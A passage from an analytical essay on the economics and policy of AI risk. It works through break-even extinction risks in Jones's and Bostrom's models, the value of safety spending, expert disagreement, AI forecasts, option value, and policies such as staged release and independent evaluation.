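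- 6 + ln c if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility)
- 7 − 1/c if γ is 2

Both formulas give 6 today. If consumption rises tenfold, the first gives 8.3 and the second gives 6.9. The break-even risks are therefore 28 percent (1 − 6/8.3) and 13 percent (1 − 6/6.9).

| What AI brings if it succeeds | Break-even risk, γ = 1 | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption rises 19 percent | 2.8% | 2.6% |
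| Consumption rises tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Consumption rises a thousandfold | 54% | 14% |
| Consumption rises without limit | 100% | 14% |
| Remaining life doubles | 50% | 50% |
| Consumption rises tenfold and remaining life doubles | 64% | 57% |

The first row uses the gain that Jones and Tonetti's model gives for perfect cognitive work. For a gain that small, the shape of the utility function hardly matters. It matters a great deal for large gains, because with γ at 1 every tenfold rise in consumption adds another 2.3 to the value of a year, however rich people already are. With γ at 2, no increase in consumption, however large, can add more than 1. Doubling consumption provides half of that and a tenfold rise provides 90 percent, so further increases add little.

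A longer life avoids this problem. If people don't discount the future, a second 40 years is worth as much as the first, so doubling remaining life doubles its value and justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

Jones favours γ above 1, in line with much of the economics literature, partly because under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death. But estimates of γ come from people's choices among existing goods. If AI produced new kinds of goods, a tenfold rise in spending might be worth more than past behaviour suggests.

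### Jones's dilemma

*The A.I. Dilemma* contains two models. In the first, a society decides how long to run an AI system that raises consumption at a rate g but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. One more year brings extra consumption worth g, measured in years of consumption, and costs δ times the value of a year of life, v(c), measured the same way. The society should therefore stop when:

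v(c) = g / δ

If annual growth g is 10 percent and the annual risk of extinction δ is 1 percent, it should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, up from six today. With logarithmic utility, consumption must first rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life, v(c), equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction.

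If δ is 2 percent, the ratio g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the society should never start. With logarithmic utility, the answer therefore drops from 40 years to zero when the yearly risk rises from 1 to 2 percent. Jones describes both risks as "completely made up".

The answer also depends on how much the person choosing consumes. With γ at 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only two and a half years of their consumption, so that person would want to start even at a 2 percent yearly risk. Because poorer people have more to gain from growth, a decision that suits the average American may be too cautious for much of the world.

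In the second model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts AI. People who decline AI still get 2 percent growth a year and have a 1 percent yearly chance of dying. With γ at 2, the value of the future for each person alive today is:

7/R − 1/(R + g)

R, the rate at which the model discounts future years, is the yearly chance of dying plus 1 percent for impatience, adjusted for births. Without AI, R is 2 percent and the formula gives a value of 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, the value is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 and the break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. If AI also halves mortality, R falls to 1.5 percent, which raises the value to 458 and the break-even risk to 29 percent.

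| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The figures of 4.9 and 7.1 percent are lower than the corresponding ones in the worked example because people in this model would also get richer without AI. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* and also finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks. Houlden's results on pausing were corrected in August 2025 because a coding error had left out some cases in which a pause is the best choice.

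Halving mortality matters so much because Jones measures it in the same units as extinction, so its value doesn't shrink as people get richer. It also doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 years to 200. The column for 10 percent growth alone fits someone who expects faster growth but only ordinary medical progress.

Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting or spending money could make AI safer. His model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Many people would consider the chance of everyone dying much worse, and they should accept less risk than the table allows.

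### Paying to lower the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will build AI and asks how much it should pay to make it safer. If x is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the risk that remains is:

(1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^x

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ and ξ are both one half. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

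The recommendation falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if money could remove only a fifth of the risk. In 10 million runs with randomly chosen assumptions, the average recommendation was 8.1 percent. In a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

These amounts look far too high, even on the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. In the paper, a life is worth about 120 years' consumption by the time the danger arrives. The benefit is therefore worth about 0.4 years' consumption, a quarter of the cost.

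The equation appears to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years' spending. If all ten years' costs are counted, the first dollar spent in the main case returns only about 40 cents, so the best choice is to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the low end of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best choice in the corrected model is to spend about 8 percent of GDP a year. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still says that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers.

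The case for more modest spending is much stronger and doesn't depend on this model. Suppose the United States spent $100 billion a year on safety research for ten years, or $1 trillion in total. It has about 340 million people, whose lives are worth $3,400 trillion at $10 million each, so the spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.03 percentage points. Whether safety research can do that is an empirical question, and the model's figure for its effectiveness is an assumption.

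Even this calculation ignores future generations and people in other countries. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes, without special concern for the distant future.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mostly considers how long people would live. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some writers use, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays healthy, whereas everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance.

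He assumes people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. This figure depends on AI nearly ending ageing. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

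A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. In this version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The yearly death rate is m₀ before launch (1/40) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives a risk of 19 percent. At that level, waiting another year would lower it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during the year, and about four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the gain and the loss are about equal.

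In one scenario, the risk that launching the technology kills everyone starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the best choice in the model is to wait 9.4 years. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once, despite the 50 percent risk, because people would die of old age faster than the technology became safer.

### Impatience and better lives

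Those scenarios value a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one today, but many people care less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. Success is then less than twice as good as declining the gamble, and the highest risk worth accepting falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

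Bostrom also considers the possibility that life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer. The table applies his formulas to the two scenarios that start with a 50 percent risk.

| Assumption | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | Wait 29 years | Wait 11 years |
| 3% discounting, and life afterwards is twice as good | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years |

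Discounting encourages waiting to launch advanced AI when the main benefit is centuries of extra life, because most of those years are far off and count for little. If life would also be much better right after launch, discounting becomes a reason to hurry.

Across his tables, Bostrom finds that long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is neither fast nor negligible. In a particular case, though, the best waiting time can be sensitive to the assumptions, as the first column shows. It is less sensitive at lower risks. If the risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, launching at once is best under all three sets of assumptions.

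### Fast to capability, then a short pause

Bostrom expects moderate progress in safety research until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then a burst of progress once they can study that system and use it in the research. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year at first, then 25 percent, and eventually 2 percent as the easier problems run out.

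Bostrom therefore argues that a month's pause achieves most just after the system exists and before anyone deploys it fully. The best pause often lasts a few months or years. In many scenarios, it is also worth speeding up the earlier stage so that the most productive safety work starts sooner.

This advice depends on developers stopping. A company that raced to take the lead may be only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could lose that lead if it paused for two years. The models also assume that someone recognises when the critical stage has begun. Bostrom adds safety tests to one version. Developers launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, so the tests are useful only if the people in charge respond to a failure.

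He doesn't present the models as support for any particular policy. A badly run pause might move work to military programmes or to less careful countries, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He sees fewer such dangers when a leading company voluntarily pauses, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

### Who would want to hurry

The best launch date differs from person to person. In the scenario with no discounting and a 50 percent initial risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. A sick or very poor person also has less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it succeeds.

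Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off, as many ethical theories do, favours an earlier launch of superintelligence. The argument weakens if a full life is about 70 years and further years add little. On that view, a child who dies at ten loses far more than a man who dies at 80. Bostrom rejects this view because much of what makes extra years unattractive today is illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

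The worse off also might not get the treatment. If it were expensive, or if they had lost their bargaining power, an early launch would expose them to the risk without giving them the extra centuries.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

A patient who agrees to surgery risks their own life, whereas the developers of superintelligence would risk everyone's. Bostrom acknowledges that different groups want different launch dates, but his main models maximise an average. Delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it, but that doesn't explain why a few companies should make the choice. A vote or an international agreement would give other people some say.

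Averages can also hide very unequal outcomes. Bostrom says the chance of catastrophe in his model could stand for the expected share of people who die. Suppose superintelligence were certain to kill 96 percent of humanity and give the other 4 percent 1,400 years each. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56, so developing it would be worthwhile under the simplest version of the model. Almost no one would accept that outcome, which suggests that average life expectancy alone is a poor basis for the decision.

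Another objection is that longer life may come without superintelligence, from ordinary medicine or from narrower AI systems. Suppose people had a 10 percent chance of getting the same 1,400 years that way. Their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 87 percent. With a 50 percent chance, the break-even risk would fall to 49 percent.

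Bostrom considers what happens if death rates fall to the post-launch level before launch. At a 3 percent discount rate, the best pauses get longer, but not dramatically. At 1.5 percent, they can become very long when the remaining risk is high. He expects such a medical breakthrough to be more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away. But he treats it as a separate scenario and doesn't assign it a probability, so the launch times in his main results may be too early.

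Critics object most strongly that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He has said that he doesn't endorse this view all things considered, but thinks it is worth working out because it could be part of a more plausible ethical view. Critics add that existing people themselves care whether humanity continues. Bostrom suspects that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because people love their parents as well as their children. His argument addresses concern for relatives, but not the wish for humanity to have a future at all.

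### Counting people who are not yet born

Let G be how many times better the lives of existing people become if AI succeeds. Let F be the value of all future generations, measured in multiples of what existing people's remaining lives are worth without AI. If AI doesn't change how good future generations' lives are, then:

break-even risk = (G − 1) / (G + F)

If humanity kept its present population for a million years, F would be about 25,000, because existing people have 40 years left on average.

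| Gain to existing people | Future people don't count | F = 100 | F = 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold consumption, γ = 2 (G = 1.15) | 13% | 0.15% | 0.0006% |
| Twice the remaining life (G = 2) | 50% | 1% | 0.004% |
| 1,400 years instead of 40 (G = 35) | 97% | 25% | 0.14% |

Even a little concern for future people can therefore change the answer. Someone who gives each future life 1/250 of the weight of a present one should use the middle column even if humanity would last a million years. Others think we have no duty to bring people into existence, however happy they would be, and would use the first column.

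The result changes again if taking the gamble is the only way for future generations to get AI's benefits too. A successful gamble then makes every life G times as good, and the break-even risk returns to 1 − 1/G, however many people are still to be born. Jones similarly finds that, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, putting more weight on the future lowers his break-even risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves mortality.

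The 91 percent figure partly reflects his assumption that the birth rate stays fixed. Lower mortality then keeps the population larger at every later date, so the total amount of future life in the calculation rises elevenfold. In a simpler example, he instead fixes the number of births and doubles the length of each life, and the figure is 50 percent.

In both of Jones's examples, a society that declines AI never gets the longer lives. If it could instead build a safer system in 50 years, later generations would still get nearly all the benefits, but most people alive now would be dead by then. So the interests of present and future people conflict most when waiting makes AI much safer, and the conflict largely disappears when a refusal would be permanent.

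### Between success and extinction

In the main versions of these models, AI either succeeds or kills everyone. This leaves out most of the failures that don't kill anyone, such as lost knowledge, lock-in, gradual disempowerment, growth held back by weak links, and gains that go to a few owners. Bostrom mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might let many people live, and treats this as a reason to tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. His argument holds only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

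Suppose AI might leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship, where a year of life is worth 3 instead of today's 6. Let q be the chance of that outcome. Returning to the tenfold rise in consumption with γ at 2, the gamble is worthwhile if:

(1 − p − q) × 6.9 + q × 3 ≥ 6

With no chance of dictatorship, the break-even risk of extinction is 13 percent, as before. If the chance of dictatorship, q, is 10 percent, the break-even risk falls to 7.4 percent. If q is above about 23 percent, the gamble isn't worth taking even if extinction is impossible. If life under the dictatorship were as bad as present life is good, with a value of −6, a 7 percent chance of it would rule out the gamble.

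Unequal gains can have almost as large an effect, even when nobody becomes worse off. Suppose average consumption rises tenfold, but the whole increase goes to one person in ten. Those people consume 91 times as much as before, while the other nine in ten risk their lives for no gain. The break-even risk for society as a whole falls from 13 to 1.6 percent.

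## How to judge the balance when experts disagree

Someone who has worked out a break-even risk still has to judge whether the real risk is higher or lower, and informed people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody has a sound basis for such an estimate. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past records, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules and the deck. For AI catastrophes there are no such records and no precise model, so every estimate is a personal judgement.

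A risk estimate like 10 percent looks more exact than it is. But governments have to decide anyway, because doing nothing is also a decision. Judging whether a risk is above some threshold is easier than estimating its size. Knowing what the experts disagree about also helps, because new evidence can settle only some disputes.

### What experts disagree about

Most disputes about AI and progress are over how fast AI will improve, how much weak links will limit its effects, whether people can repair the harm it does, and whose welfare counts.

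Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They broke each argument into premises, paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic, and looked for premises that could not both be true. The table covers only root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement.

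| What the two sides disagreed about | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% |
| What is true now | 19% | 7.5% |
| What is desirable | 11% | 7% |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether well-behaved AI systems could make it possible to recover from a disaster. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate many jobs. Dalio thinks the gains will go to a few people unless governments act. He also thinks a change that is good on average can still require urgent help for the people it hurts.

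One podcast is a narrow sample, and the language models had to guess at premises speakers left unstated. Human coders checked the results for only 30 speakers. But Koçak and colleagues report that a separate project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, also found that the experts disagreed more about causes and forecasts than about morals.

In the formal models, by contrast, values matter a great deal. Whether future generations count can move the break-even risk from 97 percent to 0.14 percent. Both findings can be right, because almost everyone opposes extinction and podcast guests therefore rarely disagree about it. They would probably disagree much more about values if the host asked what chance of extinction they would accept in return for a much longer life.

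### Normal technology or intelligence explosion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades because conditions outside the laboratory limit how fast that can happen. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken far longer to develop because they had to learn on real roads without killing anyone. Test results can also mislead. A sepsis-detection tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

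The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks such arguments will soon be out of date. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its researchers predict that within two to ten years AI will start repeatedly improving itself, leading to far more capable systems. On this view, the most important weak links are in AI research, so AI can remove them. If they are in hospitals, roads and factories instead, they will delay even very capable AI. oliviahelens adds that a gradual start proves little, because AI's effects could still end up unlike those of any earlier technology.

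AI's dangers could arrive quickly even if its benefits arrive slowly. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI is changing jobs slowly but expects it to become dangerous quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agree that attackers, unlike hospitals, don't have to reorganise before using a new tool, but they think society can strengthen its defences without drastic controls.

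The two camps also wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

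They also agreed that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Results in mathematics from 2026 already count heavily against that prediction, so a prediction can be wrong even when both sides of a debate agree on it.

### What the forecasts mean

The newest forecast of fast AI progress is a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The group's *AI 2040*, from July, is a recommendation, but it also gives a date for what would happen if governments did nothing.

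| Who and when | Forecast | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 | An intelligence explosion |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | 2030, unless governments act | Superintelligence |
| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | About 2.5 percent growth by 2075 | The economy, if automation continues at its past pace |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, May 2026 | Unlikely | Rapid and widespread job losses, with no threshold given |

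These forecasts are about different events, so several of them could be right. AI research could speed up sharply in 2027 while GDP grows at its usual rate for years. In the joint article, Kapoor and Narayanan also expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Even if they are right, AI could take over many other jobs.

A forecast can also sound more impressive than its definition warrants. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. But the question is about exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science, and a system could pass those exams without being able to do anyone's job.

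Forecasts of early AGI change a lot. In April 2025, one of three *AI 2027* authors thought strong AGI was as likely as not by 2028, and the other two thought so by 2031. By November their dates were two to four years later, and a year after that their organisation was writing about 2027 again. New evidence should change forecasts, but changes this large suggest leaving a wide margin around any single date.

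Longer forecasts have been both too high and too low. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal mining to argue that technological progress keeps accelerating. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis made the opposite mistake. He fitted an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to the growth of internet use and expected it to stop at around 72 percent of people. Internet use in the United States is now about 92 percent. Early in a boom, the same data can fit either endless growth or a plateau.

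Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate depends on questions that may never have scientific answers, including whether machines can be truly intelligent and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. They also ask whether new ideas will arrive faster than new bottlenecks. This last question seems more open to evidence than they allow, since researchers can track how much work AI takes over and whether progress speeds up as a result.

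They also warn that people who believe AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to race for it, which makes AGI more likely. A forecast from a company building AGI is therefore partly a statement of the company's plans.

### How to test a claim

Six questions can help a reader judge a hopeful or alarming claim about AI:

1. What could someone measure, and by when? "AI will transform medicine" can never be proved wrong, but "AI will cut deaths from sepsis by a fifth by 2030" can.
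2. How far does the evidence reach along the chain from capability to welfare? In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.
3. Does the evidence come from an experiment, a model or an anecdote?
4. What does the speaker gain if people believe the claim? A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to want independent evidence.
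5. What happened in similar cases, including those that ended differently?
6. What would change the conclusion?

### A hopeful claim

In July 2026, Barak predicted in Windows on Theory that AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers in computer security, but he didn't say by when. A testable version would be that hospitals and local governments will lose fewer working days to cyberattacks in 2030 than they did in 2025.

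Barak's arguments are mostly about what AI can do, but for patients to benefit, hospitals also have to buy AI defences and install the repairs. He relies on reasoning and examples, and there are examples on both sides. OpenAI's agents exposed the flaw in Brotli, but they also broke into Hugging Face. He works for OpenAI, which would lose business if governments restricted its models. He says the opinions are his own, and he spends most of the essay on how AI could go wrong.

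His view has some historical support. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automatic tools anyone can download for free have for years been far better than people at finding software flaws. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems and more money to spend on using the tools. But the first computer worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and 15-year-olds brought down major websites.

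Barak's claim is therefore plausible in the long run, but there is little evidence that it will hold over the next few years, especially for small organisations. If attacks on hospitals kept getting worse for several years after good AI defences became cheap, that would be a strong reason to doubt the claim.

### An alarming claim

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues warned that years of AI progress could fit into months or less. The word "could" makes this warning hard to refute. A firmer version is that at some point before 2029, AI will improve as much in six months as it previously did in three years, a sixfold acceleration.

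Even then, the claim would be about capability. Faster progress hurts people only if it leads to something like misuse or a loss of control, and it might also bring cures sooner.

The main measurement behind the claim is Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for AI's share of the company's research and development. The weak-link formula for research suggests that if AI does 26 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.3, unlimited computing power would raise research capacity by at most 54 percent. A sixfold increase would require AI to do about 71 percent of the tasks. Progress might need more than that, because ideas tend to get harder to find. The comparison is loose, since AI also helps people with work that they still lead.

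The share rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, but two data points are too few to establish a reliable trend. If the share kept multiplying at that rate, it would have reached 100 percent in October 2026, whereas at a steady 5 points a month it would reach 100 percent in November 2027. It could also level off long before then.

Some of the authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which benefit when investors believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful, but they signed in a personal capacity and ask for oversight that would restrict their employers. The historical evidence is mostly against their view. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so each added researcher has contributed less and less, though no earlier technology could do research itself.

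The claim is worth preparing for, but nobody has shown that it is true. According to InfoCom, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems improve. The claim would look weak if AI did 80 percent of the work and progress barely sped up, and much stronger if progress doubled while people still led most of the work.

### When waiting is worth the cost

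Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. Suppose a project is equally likely to gain 10 or to permanently lose 20. Acting now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, and refusing has a value of 0, so refusing is better.

Now suppose people can wait a year, losing 1, and then learn whether the project is good. Half the time it is, and they go ahead and gain 10. Otherwise they refuse and lose nothing more. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, which is better than either acting or refusing today.

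Real evidence is less reliable. If it is right 70 percent of the time, good news still leaves a 30 percent chance of losing 20, so acting on it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The news is good only half the time, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5, and refusing at once is better.

| How often the evidence is right | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 60% | −1 |
| 70% | −0.5 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 90% | 2.5 |
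| 100% | 4 |

Waiting is worthwhile once the evidence is right more than about 73 percent of the time. If it is less reliable than that, waiting longer for a second, independent piece of evidence can still be worthwhile. Suppose the evidence is right 70 percent of the time. If people wait another year after good news, losing a further 1, and act only if the news is good again, the plan is worth 0.05, which makes it barely worth doing.

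A small trial can be as good as waiting. Suppose a developer first releases the system to a tenth of its users, and this shows whether it is safe. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, a bad system does 2 units of harm instead of 20, and a good one still brings all 10 units of benefit. The trial is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4. But if one user is enough to cause the whole disaster, for example by making a weapon, the trial is worth −5, the same as a full release.

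*Radical Optionality* argues that governments should keep their options open because nobody knows what advanced AI will be able to do or which rules will suit it. The calculation supports this only if governments learn something while they wait. Barak finds a pause most attractive as a way to give safety research time to catch up. He is less sure that politicians would use the time, since governments responded to Covid within weeks but have taken decades to respond to climate change.

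### How failures affect one another

Some failures of progress protect people from other failures. If weak links keep growth slow, employers still need human workers, so wages hold up and people keep their bargaining power. Courts and legislatures also have longer to adapt. But patients wait longer for cures, and governments have less money to help those who lose their jobs.

Other failures make mistakes last longer. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a country makes a serious mistake with AI, such as letting a faulty system decide who gets hospital treatment. If doctors can spot the problem and voters can remove the officials responsible, perhaps one such mistake in ten lasts, so the chance of a lasting mistake is 3 percent. If doctors rely on AI so much that they no longer notice the problem, four in ten might last, raising the chance to 12 percent. If the officials also no longer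 need anyone's vote, eight in ten might last, raising it to 24 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how lost expertise and concentrated power can do great damage even if they don't cause any new mistakes.

Adding up the probabilities of different failures gives the chance that at least one will happen only when the failures can't happen together, such as growth that is too slow and growth that is too fast to manage in the same decade. If four failures each have a 30 percent chance, the sum is 120 percent, which is impossible. The chance of at least one is 76 percent if the failures are independent, and 30 percent if they all have the same cause and always occur together.

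Even if we knew the correct probability of at least one failure, we would know little about how bad things would be. A country might cope easily with either slow growth or a powerful AI company alone, but not with both if voters blame the company for the slow growth and can't regulate it.

A remedy for one danger can also worsen another. Barak notes that restricting access to the best models concentrates power, while wide access can help attackers. Someone who worries about only one of these dangers will tend to underestimate the harm their preferred solution could do.

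### Policies that make sense under either view

A government can act without first deciding which experts are right by looking for policies that would help in several possible futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* distinguishes such futures by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. The table compares four policies under fast and gradual progress.

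| Policy | If AI spreads gradually | If an intelligence explosion is near | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience, such as backups and early warning systems | Limits the damage from accidents and attacks | Still helps, but may take too long to build | Public money and cooperation among many agencies |
| Staged release | Reveals faults while few people are exposed | Gives defenders some time, but doesn't cover AI used inside the company that built it | Later benefits for most users |
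| Independent evaluation | Shows customers and regulators which systems work | Could reveal an acceleration that companies would otherwise keep secret | Expert staff, and slower releases |
| Faster protective technology, such as vaccines and secure software | Pays off even without AI attacks | Helps if it arrives before the dangerous capabilities do | Research money, some of it wasted |

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. They think many resilience measures, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government, would help whatever AI turns out to be. They acknowledge that part of their programme would help only if AI is a normal technology, as they believe. Releasing models openly and encouraging competition would spread the benefits of such a technology but might make a superintelligent one harder to control.

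Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also has a practical weakness. It requires many agencies and companies to work together, and the American government is bad at coordinating them. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier. But Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are at most months behind the best ones, so restrictions would mainly provide a few months to strengthen defences.

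The case for staged release is strongest when harm grows with the number of users, as in the trial above. Barak adds that wide release lets millions of people find faults, while a system used only inside a laboratory or an intelligence agency can fail without anyone outside noticing. But developers can't take back a model once they publish it for anyone to download, so the first stage has to come before publication.

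Independent evaluation has the broadest support. Both sides in the joint article want outside auditors to test advanced systems regularly, but they disagree about how much power the results should give governments. In June 2026, Amodei proposed letting governments block a model that fails its tests, according to Public TV. Chan and colleagues would also limit how fast capabilities may grow. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers would keep expanding with each new technology.

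*AI 2040* goes furthest by recommending a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence for ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also force companies to be more open and would spread power among more companies and countries, aims that Narayanan and Kapoor share. But the two sides still disagree widely about what a slowdown means. Rodriguez and Cox describe an economy that roughly doubles every year even under the plan, while growth in Jones and Tonetti's fast case is only about 10 percent in 2040.

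Governments could prepare for both possibilities by deciding in advance which measurements would justify stronger action. For instance, they might agree to limit new training runs if auditors found that AI was doing most of the research at two leading companies and that progress had become twice as fast. A rule like this would restrict nothing if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and if they are wrong, officials would already have agreed on what counts as an emergency.
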